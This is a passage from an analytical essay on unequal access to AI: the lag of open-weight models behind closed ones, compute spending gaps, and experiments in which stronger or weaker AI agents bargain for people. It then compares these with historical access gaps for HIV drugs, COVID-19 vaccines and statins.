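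A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap using tests by the evaluator METR, which rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. It puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed models, and estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months will leave a wider gap in ability.

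Public benchmarks may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, in ways that help it less with unfamiliar problems. The lag also varies by field. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of that length would put an open-weight equivalent in October or November.

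All these figures measure the lag from the day a closed model became available. Raschka notes that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their staff may be further ahead of open-weight users than the published lags suggest.

### From a better version to a larger amount

When everyone can get a good model within months, the remaining difference is how much of it they can use. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) writes that he pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and has begun to run out of his allowance, sometimes for days at a time. The $100 plan would give him five times as much, but he would have to give up other things to pay for it. He expects the problem to become serious for poorer people if AI agents end up managing money, claiming benefits and running errands, because those who can buy more computing will get more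 done.

O'Malley's five-to-one choice is far smaller than the differences that already exist. According to Tunguz, an investor who has analysed OpenAI's figures, the median researcher at the company used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August. A typical researcher was running four agents in parallel. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median had reached $2,400 a day by late 2026, valued at list prices. This fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day.

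The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is 2,500 times the $240 annual cost of a $20 monthly subscription. The true ratio is probably smaller, because a subscriber may get more than $20 worth of tokens a month. If the monthly allowance would cost $200 at list prices, the ratio is 250. OpenAI also doesn't pay its own list prices, so it spends less than $600,000 per researcher and has an advantage over any outside laboratory that has to buy the same amount from it.

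Falling prices could make today's heavy use ordinary. If prices fall 13-fold a year, $600,000 worth of AI would cost as much as a $20 subscription in about three years. If they only halve each year, as in Zhu's index, this would take about eleven years, and if the cost of a completed task has stopped falling, it won't happen at all. Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers will probably keep increasing their own use. It grew more than fortyfold between late March and mid-August, far faster than prices fell over the same months by any estimate, so cheaper AI has not so far led them to spend less.

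Someone who uses 2,500 times as much AI surely doesn't get 2,500 times as much done, because near-identical agents produce overlapping work, as Sharp and colleagues point out. The gap in usage matters most in work that splits into many separate attempts, such as running experiments or searching for flaws in software, and matters little for small tasks such as writing a letter.

Income limits how much AI most people can afford. A $20 monthly subscription costs 0.4% of an income of $60,000 a year and 12% of an income of $2,000. Even if companies charged the same price everywhere, people in poor countries would buy much less AI, and many would depend on free versions with low usage limits. Employers widen the gap, since an engineer at a rich company can use far more AI than she would pay for herself.

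Some gaps between countries would remain even if AI were free. An agent that runs in a distant data centre is useless to a farmer with no signal, and a company has little reason to build good speech recognition for a language with few paying customers. Mozilla describes local projects that address both problems. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline from a model that runs on the phone. Neither project needed a frontier model. For uses like these, the ability to adapt a modest model and run it locally matters more than a few months' delay in getting frontier models.

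### Can open weights and public computing keep the gap short?

Supporters of open weights can point to all of this. They can also point out that nobody can switch off an open-weight model for everyone, the way Anthropic switched off its newest models in June. Open weights also hold down the prices of closed models. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Competition may also explain Luna's sudden price cut, since Woolf reads OpenAI's own chart as showing that, without the cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company known for its open weights. Mozilla has long campaigned for open technology, but the 4.4-month lag it reports is close to Epoch AI's figure.

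Public computing capacity could help people who cannot afford to train or run these models. Mozilla's main example is a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Most developers of open-weight models release much less. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can use such models, but they can't fully check how the developers made them or rebuild them.

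Running costs are the most immediate difficulty. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has. Most users must therefore rent it from a company with a data centre. They can choose between companies, which keeps prices down, but they still pay for every use. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leaders less than they appear to, because the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Users benefit from falling prices whichever companies win, but the closed companies may keep most of the customers, and with them the revenue to train the next model.

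The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that the cost of a task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it, but that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and many people keep paying for them. Open weights therefore strengthen the access effect without removing the performance effect.

The risk of misuse is a reason to want some delay. Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities immediately and irreversibly, and Pilz and colleagues advise developers to be cautious about it because society needs time to prepare for dangerous abilities. According to an October 2026 report described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks needed only one click from the victim and cost around $1,000 to produce, which many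 criminals can afford. Keeping the weights secret would have made this harder, but only until rising compute efficiency let others train a similar model. As with Project Glasswing, the strongest argument for restriction therefore supports a delay of months. It doesn't justify keeping harmless uses closed, or keeping a model closed once equivalents are widely available.

A public computing programme on a fixed budget would fall further behind every year, because frontier training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Governments would probably achieve more by paying to run good open-weight models for universities, hospitals and small firms. That would address the gap in how much AI people can use, which is a factor of hundreds or thousands, whereas a national frontier model would address a gap of a few months in how recent their models are. A national model makes more sense where developers neglect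 a language or where a government fears losing access to foreign models.

Both remedies also depend on a few suppliers. Interconnects describes the use of open-weight models as heavily concentrated, even though many developers release them. The strongest come from China, and by Raschka's measure an American user who refused to rely on them would be about three months further behind. These developers have no obligation to keep releasing models. If they stopped, everyone could keep the models they had already downloaded. But the present 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index could nearly triple within a year, because the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

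Chips are harder to share than models because they can't be downloaded. Universities, governments and companies that host open-weight models compete with the developers of closed models for AI chips from the same few makers, above all Nvidia. When chips are scarce, public spending on computing mainly changes who gets them, and the richest buyers help set the price.

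## Experiments in which some people have better AI than others

Differences in which AI people use, or how much of it, matter only if they change what people end up with. Experiments can measure this by randomly assigning people different models and comparing the results, but benchmarks can't, since they usually test models without their users. So far, people with weaker AI lose most clearly when AI agents bargain for them autonomously. A better model makes less difference when people do the work themselves and AI only helps.

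### A market with unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system, and the employees could not step in.

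Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. In one of the all-Opus markets, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods. The employees did not know which market was real or how the four differed until they had answered a survey.

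In the mixed markets, Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent would, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so these differences were about an eighth of the mean. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing better opportunities rather than from better haggling. The average participant made between five and six deals, so using Haiku instead of Opus would have cost them roughly $14 through worse prices alone.

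The two price effects nearly cancel out, so the estimates imply that the price would rise by only 23 cents if buyer and seller both switched from Haiku to Opus. In haggling, then, Opus was largely a positional good, valuable mainly because the other side had a worse model. The two extra deals may be an exception, if Opus found trades that Haiku would have missed.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents scored 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents may not realise that they are losing out. The ratings support this, especially as the survey showed participants the results of all four markets. The evidence from people's overall preferences is weaker. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results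 with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference.

The stakes were small, and the participants were volunteers from a single AI company, which sells both models and benefits if customers believe that the more expensive one gets better deals. The real market used only Opus, so nobody lost money to a better agent. On the other hand, these were colleagues trading unwanted belongings, and one asked his agent to be nice. A business that relied on such deals for income would have more reason to exploit a weak agent.

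### Does the stronger agent always win?

Experiments outside Anthropic have also found that weaker agents lose money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another in simulated sales of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. When weaker models faced the strong model DeepSeek-R1, they paid about 2% more as buyers and received 9.5% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bargained against itself. The 9.5% is a share of the sale price, so a seller whose costs were 90% of that price would lose nearly all its profit. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better terms as both buyers and sellers.

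Weak agents also made plain mistakes. One small Qwen model went over its user's budget in about 12% of cases. A rich user with a careless agent could also get a worse deal than a poorer user. Agents with larger budgets tended to accept the first affordable price, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price.

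In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, the seller didn't, and they had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu tested every combination of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini as buyer and seller, and measured the buyer's share of the two sides' combined profit.

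| | GPT-5-mini as buyer | GPT-5.2 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini as seller** | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5.2 as seller** | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The split was most even when the stronger model bought from the weaker one, because the buyer's advantage offset the tendency of OpenAI's models to favour the seller. Whether buying or selling, GPT-5.2 got more than GPT-5-mini would have got from the same opponent.

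When models from different companies negotiated, capability no longer predicted which would get more of the profit. Alibaba's best model in the experiment, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the profit when selling to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Gemini-3-Pro opened with aggressive demands, whereas Qwen3-Max passively added a margin to its costs when selling.

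Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of this. Project Deal compared models from one company, which are likely to share bargaining habits, so capability was the main thing that varied. Models from different companies also differ in how they bargain, and Liang and Xu could not tell which part of their training was responsible. The experiments also differed in what the agents bargained over. With a used bike, only the price is negotiated, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a supply contract, both sides can also gain by getting the quantity right. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the best models captured 98.9% of the possible profit and the weakest group 91.0%, so some of what weak agents lose goes to neither side.

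### Model or instructions?

In Project Deal, instructions seemed to make little difference, so clever instructions may not give people who cannot afford the best model a cheap way to catch up. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively were no more likely to sell their goods and paid no less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices.

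Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

Other researchers have found larger effects from instructions. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated on their behalf. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the results varied more than when people negotiated for themselves. People who write better instructions may therefore have an advantage even when everyone uses the same model.

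Liang and Xu tested a more precise instruction by giving each agent a number for its patience, meaning how much of a deal's value remained after each extra round of bargaining. More patient agents got a larger share. The experimental conditions explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

The patience number in an AI buyer's instructions does not have to match its owner's real patience. When the owner lost little from delay, a GPT-5-mini buyer earned about $234 more if its instructions made it less patient than its owner, probably because it wasted fewer rounds. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 against the same seller model raised the buyer's profit by about $169. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of negotiations and because Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing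 the results. Still, it suggests that changing one number for free can raise profit about as much as using a better model. Vaguely telling the buyer to be tough probably raises profit much less.

Anyone can copy a good setting once it is known, so this kind of advantage should spread faster than one that depends on an expensive model. But the best setting varied with the model, the role and the cost of delay, which favors a company that can test many settings over thousands of deals over someone who buys a car every ten years.

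Agents also need information about what their owners want. In Project Swap, each agent chatted with its owner for five minutes and then ranked ten books. It put a pair of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents had too little information about their owners, rather than because they traded badly. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. For some purchases, an ordinary agent with years of its owner's records might do better than the best model without them.

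### When one person's AI helps the others

People can bargain with AI without hurting those on the other side. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players, so the right swap could make both sides better off. Everyone in a group had the same AI, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game it suggested moves, in another it commented on the player's own ideas, and in a third it could take over the player's turn.

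When some players handed their turns to the AI, those who played without it earned 21.6% more. The AI proposed better swaps than people did, and its trading partners shared the gains. Of the three versions of the AI, only the one that could take over a turn significantly raised a group's total earnings. With the other two, players often changed or ignored good advice and went back to the kinds of trade that people make without AI. Yet 44% of participants liked the version that gave suggestions best, while 19% preferred the one that could take over a turn.

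Finding good trades that nobody has noticed can make both sides richer, unlike haggling over a fixed item. Most real negotiations involve some of both. *Choose Your Agent* also gave every player in a group access to the same AI, so it didn't test whether the benefits would remain if one player's AI were much stronger than the others'.

### Better models in human hands

When people stay in charge of the work, they seem to reduce the differences between models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or no model. They wrote reports, analysed data and prepared presentations, and experts in their field graded the results. Participants whose grades were high enough earned double the basic pay.

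Having any model at all raised total earnings per minute by 146%, because people worked faster and more of them earned the bonus. Having a newer model mattered much less. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8%, which would let someone do about 9% more work in the same time. Better models produced better work when used alone, but the people who used them didn't get higher grades than people with older models. Merali suggests that users stop improving their work once it seems good enough. The bonus may have encouraged this, because a grade of 7 out of 7 earned no more than a 5.

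On these figures, someone whose model is a year out of date is at a small disadvantage, and someone with no AI is at a very large one. But those figures come from participants using ordinary chatbots on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. The gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with outside software, which today's agents handle far better. Merali warns that the set-up may understate what AI can do on such tasks. Together with the bargaining experiments, the result suggests that differences between models will matter more as people hand over whole tasks to AI, as they did in Project Deal, where nobody could correct a Haiku agent's bad offer or spoil a good one from Opus.

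### Who gains when everyone has the same AI?

People with access to the same AI don't always benefit equally. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. On average, workers with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced workers gained the most. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

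In an earlier paper, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) found a similar pattern among 300 professional translators. As models improved, lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as higher-skilled ones. In both cases, the AI supplied much of the skill that the weaker workers lacked.

An experiment in Kenya found that access to AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave randomly chosen small-business owners an AI adviser that they could message on their phones. It had no effect on average, but owners whose businesses had already been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

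The type of work probably explains much of the difference. A support worker gets a specific problem from a customer and can use the suggested reply with little change. A business owner has to decide which problem to ask about, judge whether the advice suits the business and carry it out. AI can narrow the gap between people when it provides a skill that some of them lack, and widen the gap when using it well takes judgement that only some of them have.

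Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows both patterns in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs had evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 29% of those by everyone else. A lawyer or a manager could therefore do nearly as well as a programmer. Both groups improved over seven months, but the five-point gap did not change.

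Knowledge of the problem mattered more than the ability to program. Users who seemed to be novices at their task had a confirmed success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or better. The agent also did more for experts, taking about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Most of the improvement came from reaching an intermediate level, so people don't need to be leading specialists to benefit.

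These results are only correlations. A model judged each user's expertise and looked for signs of success in the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Still, the pattern fits the Kenyan result and supports Sharp and colleagues' point that an agent's value depends partly on its user's knowledge of the field.

### From a few dollars to a compounding advantage

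Gains of a few dollars per deal could compound if users spent them on better agents, which then won them more. This would favour people who already trade a lot, because a better agent costs the same however much its owner trades. Suppose the better agent costs an extra $80 a month, the difference between ChatGPT's $20 and $100 plans, and saves its owner 2% on every purchase, the amount that weak buyers overpaid in *The Automated but Risky Game*. It would then pay for itself only if its owner spent more than $48,000 a year through it. A household that spends $15,000 a year would pay $960 to save $300, while a company that buys $100 million of supplies would save $2 million for the same fee. Households can't haggle over most of what they buy today, so their real savings would be even smaller.

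This loop soon reaches a limit if everyone can buy the same top model. The company in the example can't buy a better model with its $2 million, though it can run more agents, test more instructions or invest the money elsewhere. Its advantage also disappears if its suppliers buy the top model too, just as the price effects in Project Deal nearly cancelled out. The loop could run much longer if the largest customers got unreleased models, or if an agent improved with each deal and its owner kept the improvements.

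The fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest another reason a gap might last. People who don't know that their agent is losing them money have no reason to replace it. In the simple model of a lead, this slows diffusion even when they could afford a better agent. A service that compared the prices different agents obtained for the same goods could show users the difference, which they can't discover from a single deal.

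*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies that other researchers have proposed: providing a basic agent service for everyone, and certifying agents' abilities so that they deal only with agents of similar strength. Matching would protect weak agents from strong ones, but it would not make them competent. When Liang and Xu had each of their weakest models negotiate with a copy of itself, one side lost money in 19.2% of the agreements, even though the instructions forbade such deals. This never happened in agreements between copies of the best models. Consumers also have to buy from large companies, which are unlikely to use a weak agent for the consumers' benefit. A good basic service therefore looks more useful than matching, particularly if it checks every contract for losses before agreeing to it.

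*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the inequalities people already face, and argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. A buyer who now accepts whatever price a platform shows might gain more from a mediocre agent than she loses to the seller's better one. The bargaining experiments can't settle this because they compare weak agents with strong ones, not with having no agent.

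No experiment yet seems to have given people unequal agents and followed them long enough to see whether the gap grows. Project Deal lasted a week, and its participants could not use their profits to upgrade. A better test would run for months and let people keep what they earned, see how others were doing, and pay for a stronger agent. It would show whether those who started with weak agents upgraded and caught up, or fell further behind because they couldn't afford to upgrade or didn't know they needed to.

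## Costly medicines: HIV drugs between countries and statins within them

Experiments with unequal AI agents have been too short to show whether the gap between their users grows, but records of expensive new medicines cover decades. Patients in rich countries had effective HIV treatment years before most patients in Africa, and richer Americans took up statins, which lower cholesterol, sooner than poorer ones. In both cases the price eventually fell by almost 90% or more, and the drugs reached far more people. Early patients gained health and often years of life, but almost no power to keep others from getting the drugs. The harm fell on those who had to wait, many of whom died before treatment reached them.

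### HIV treatment after 1996

From late 1996, doctors in rich countries could treat HIV with a combination of three drugs, which turned a fatal infection into a chronic condition. A year's supply cost $10,000 to $15,000. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that only one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa had treatment in 2000.

Besides high prices, treatment in poor countries faced opposition from UN agencies, academics and major donors, who wanted to spend the money on prevention instead, according to *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate from the early 2000s that 6 million people could benefit from the drugs immediately. At $10,000 per person, their drugs would have cost $60 billion a year if the price had stayed the same, but the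 price was high mainly because patents kept competitors out.

In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla publicly offered all countries a three-drug combination for $350 a year. The lowest price the patent holders had announced for the same drugs was about $1,000. Figures from 't Hoen and colleagues and from *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* show how price and use changed over the decade.

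| Year | Lowest price for a year's treatment | People treated in developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About $10,000 | Very few |
| 2001 | $350 | Fewer than 400,000 |
| 2006 | $142 | 2 million |
| About 2010 | $67 | More than 5 million |

By 2012 the number had reached 9.7 million, according to *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries*. In 2023 the Global Fund, an international body that pays for much of this treatment, negotiated a price below $45 for a year's supply of a newer, better drug combination.

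Treatment spread much more slowly than the price fell. Almost six years after Cipla's offer, only about a quarter of the people in developing countries who needed treatment were getting it. The number in need also kept rising, partly because the WHO repeatedly advised doctors to start treatment earlier. Its 2013 guidelines raised the number of eligible patients to 25.9 million.

Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard (2008) estimated that more than 330,000 people died because South Africa was slow to provide HIV drugs between 2000 and 2005. Price was only part of the reason for the delay. President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government resisted offering the drugs even as they became cheaper. The estimate covers six years in one country, so the number of deaths across Africa that earlier treatment could have prevented is surely much larger.

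### What brought the price down

Cipla could copy the drugs because India's Patents Act of 1970 did not allow patents on medicines themselves, as *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* explains. Before 1994, half of the 98 countries in the main international patent treaty also refused to patent medicines. But that year the TRIPS agreement, which binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), required 20-year patents in every field of technology. India had until 2005 to comply, and Cipla made its offer during that transition period.

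Indian companies also made the treatment more convenient by putting three drugs into one pill. In rich countries, three companies held the patents on those drugs, and no pill combining different companies' HIV drugs in this way reached the market until 2006. Patients in poor countries therefore got a simpler treatment first. But the usual Indian pill contained stavudine, which the WHO later advised doctors to avoid because of its toxicity. Safer alternatives cost more, so a gap in quality remained after the price of basic treatment had fallen.

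Activists helped make it politically possible for governments to buy these copies. In 1998, 41 drug companies and their trade body sued the South African government over a law meant to make cheap medicines easier to get. A patients' group, the Treatment Action Campaign, intervened in the case, and the companies withdrew in April 2001 after protests around the world. That November, WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration, which affirmed that countries could interpret TRIPS in ways that protect public health.

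Governments could then use compulsory licences with less fear of retaliation. Such a licence lets another manufacturer make a patented product in return for a fee to the patent holder. According to 't Hoen and colleagues, 17 low- and middle-income countries issued compulsory licences or similar licences for government use to get HIV drugs. Brazil's 2007 licence for the drug efavirenz saved the country about $30 million a year, according to *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*. Often the threat of a compulsory licence was enough to win concessions from companies. In South Africa, for example, GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim extended voluntary licences to settle a complaint to the competition authority.

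The Medicines Patent Pool, which began work in 2010, collects voluntary licences and offers them to generic manufacturers, who pay royalties on their sales. 't Hoen was its director when she and her colleagues described it, so she had an interest in its success, but they acknowledged that it could work only if patent holders chose to cooperate. The philosophers and political scientists Buchanan, Cole and Keohane proposed an international institution to spread innovations, which would go further than the pool.

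Drug companies preferred tiered pricing, in which the patent holder sells the same product for less in poorer countries. In principle, rich countries then pay for the research and poor countries pay little more than the cost of production, but the company still decides which countries count as poor and how large a discount they get. Between May 2001 and May 2002, the price of one drug combination fell from $12,569 to $1,484 in Haiti, but only from $6,251 to $5,583 in El Salvador.

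Competition from generics lowered prices further. *A win-win solution?* cites a review of more than 7,000 purchases by developing countries between 2002 and 2007. For 15 of 18 HIV drugs, the tiered price was 23% to 498% higher than the generic price. These comparisons cover only drugs that generic companies were already making, so tiered pricing could still lower the price of a drug that no other company can make yet.

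Donors then paid for most of the expansion. The largest were the Global Fund and PEPFAR, the United States' AIDS programme. Generics made up 15% of PEPFAR's purchases of HIV drugs in 2005 and 89% in 2008, and buying them saved the programme an estimated $323 million over four years. Cheap generics had also made it realistic for donors to treat many more people. Drugs for 6 million people would have cost $840 million a year at an Indian price from the early 2000s of $140 per person, instead of $60 billion.

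Prices of the mid-1990s HIV drugs would probably have fallen in the 2010s even if nobody had fought to lower them, because the patents would have expired. The campaigns and generic companies brought the fall forward by roughly a decade, which was longer than most untreated patients with advanced disease could expect to live.

### Funding cuts and a new preventive drug

By 2025 about 32 million of the world's 41 million people with HIV were on treatment, according to figures from the United Nations' AIDS programme, UNAIDS, in EATG's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms*. That year 1.2 million people became infected and 570,000 died of AIDS-related illnesses. Both figures were the lowest in more than 30 years, but UNAIDS warned in 2026 that cuts to foreign aid would probably cause the epidemic to grow again.

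Total foreign development aid fell by 23% in 2025, according to a June brief by UNAIDS (2026). Some affected countries spent more of their own money on HIV, so total HIV funding fell by only 6%, according to The Financial Express' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls*. These countries protected treatment first, and prevention declined much more. The number of people who received preventive drugs at least once during the year fell by 38%, according to Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions as global HIV response is hit*.

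HIV drugs don't cure the infection, so patients need them for life and someone has to keep paying. Access can therefore shrink if funding falls, even while the price stays low. At $45 per person per year, pills for the 9 million untreated people would cost about $400 million a year, which is small by the standards of international aid. Testing people, staffing clinics and keeping patients in treatment are now probably harder to pay for than the drugs.

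The newest preventive drug has reached poor countries much faster than combination therapy did. Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, won US approval for HIV prevention in June 2025, with a list price of more than $28,000 a year. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports that by early November 2026 the US regulator had tentatively approved a generic from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, with a promised price of $40 a year. The generic is meant for 120 low- and middle-income countries, according to AsiaOne's *Approval of a cheap version of HIV-prevention shot lenacapavir raises hopes* (2026). The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced deliveries to Zambia and Uganda on 25 November.

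The first generic versions of lenacapavir were delivered about 17 months after US approval. Gilead, the drug's developer, had licensed generic manufacturers before regulators approved it for prevention, whereas the makers of the 1990s drugs had fought generic competition in court. Companies had probably learned from earlier campaigns that refusing a licence could hurt them more than granting one. But Gilead still chose the 120 countries the licences covered, and it left out Brazil, where it had run trials of the drug.

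By the end of March 2026, just over 6,000 people in five African countries were using lenacapavir, while an estimated 20 million people needed preventive HIV drugs, according to a June press release from UNAIDS (2026). Demand far exceeded Gilead's supply (Unitaid, *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia*, 2026). Make Medicines Affordable, a campaign group, warns that a shortage of the tablets people take when they start the injections could now delay the generic. Even with enough tablets, supplying 20 million people would cost $800 million a year at the promised price, and donors are cutting funding for prevention.

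### COVID-19 vaccines and the queue

With COVID-19 vaccines, a country's place in the queue mattered more than the price. During 2020, rich governments signed contracts for vaccines before regulators had approved them, and many ordered more doses than their populations needed. COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines for both rich and poor countries, raised money more slowly and relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer. India restricted exports in the spring of 2021. In January 2021, the head of the WHO said that at least 49 richer countries had administered more than 39 million doses in total, while one of the poorest countries had administered 25 doses.

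The advance contracts did some good for everyone, because they paid companies to expand production before anyone knew which vaccines would work. But doses were limited in the short run, so giving one to a healthy young adult in a rich country meant that a nurse or an elderly person elsewhere could not have it. There was no comparable shortage of HIV pills once generic companies could make them, and treating one patient also protected others by making that patient less likely to pass on the virus.

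By 2022 manufacturers could make more COVID-19 vaccine than countries could use. The WTO didn't agree to relax its patent rules for these vaccines until that June, after the worst of the shortage had passed. The gap in supply was much shorter than the one in HIV treatment, but it covered the months when vaccination mattered most. Scarce AI chips are more like vaccine doses than HIV pills in this respect.

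### Statins and cholesterol in the United States

Unequal access to a drug can also change who is ill within a country. Virginia Chang and Diane Lauderdale (2009) compared cholesterol levels among richer and poorer Americans in three rounds of national health surveys between 1976 and 2004. In the late 1970s, richer people tended to have higher cholesterol, which Chang attributed to their eating more red meat, butter and eggs. Statins went on sale in the late 1980s. By the last round, poorer people had the highest levels.

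Fox News' *Statins creating a social gap in cholesterol levels* reports that the richest group was 70% more likely than the poorest to take a statin, and that average cholesterol fell twice as much among wealthier Americans as among low-income Americans. Everyone's cholesterol improved, so the drug widened the gap without making poorer people worse off.

The surveys can't prove that statins caused the reversal. Richer people may also have changed their diets faster, and Chang said only that the results "support the idea that statins are partly responsible". In England, which has a public health service, richer older people still tended to have higher cholesterol after 1998. How a country pays for medicines may therefore affect whether a new drug reverses the pattern.

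Chang predicted that cheaper generic statins might narrow the gap. *Assessment of Trends in Statin Therapy for Secondary Prevention* followed American patients who already had cardiovascular disease. The share of statin users taking a generic rose from 42% in 2007 to 95% in 2016. The median monthly cost fell from $88.90 to $10.80, and the patient's out-of-pocket cost fell from $20 to $2.

Her prediction seems to have been right about income. *Socioeconomic disparities and life's essential 8* analyzed national surveys from 1999 to 2018 and found no consistent differences in cholesterol between income groups. But that period overlaps with the years in which Chang and Lauderdale found a difference, so part of the change may come from how the researchers measured the difference.

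Racial gaps in the use of cholesterol drugs did not close. *National Trends in Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Use of Recommended Therapies* found that use rose among Black, Hispanic and White patients with diseased arteries between 1999 and 2020, but by the end of that period Black patients were still 24 percentage points less likely than White patients to take these drugs, and Hispanic patients 18 points less likely. A cost of $2 a month can hardly explain gaps that large. Patients also need a doctor who tests their cholesterol, prescribes the drug and persuades them to keep taking it.

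### Why one gap closes and another opens

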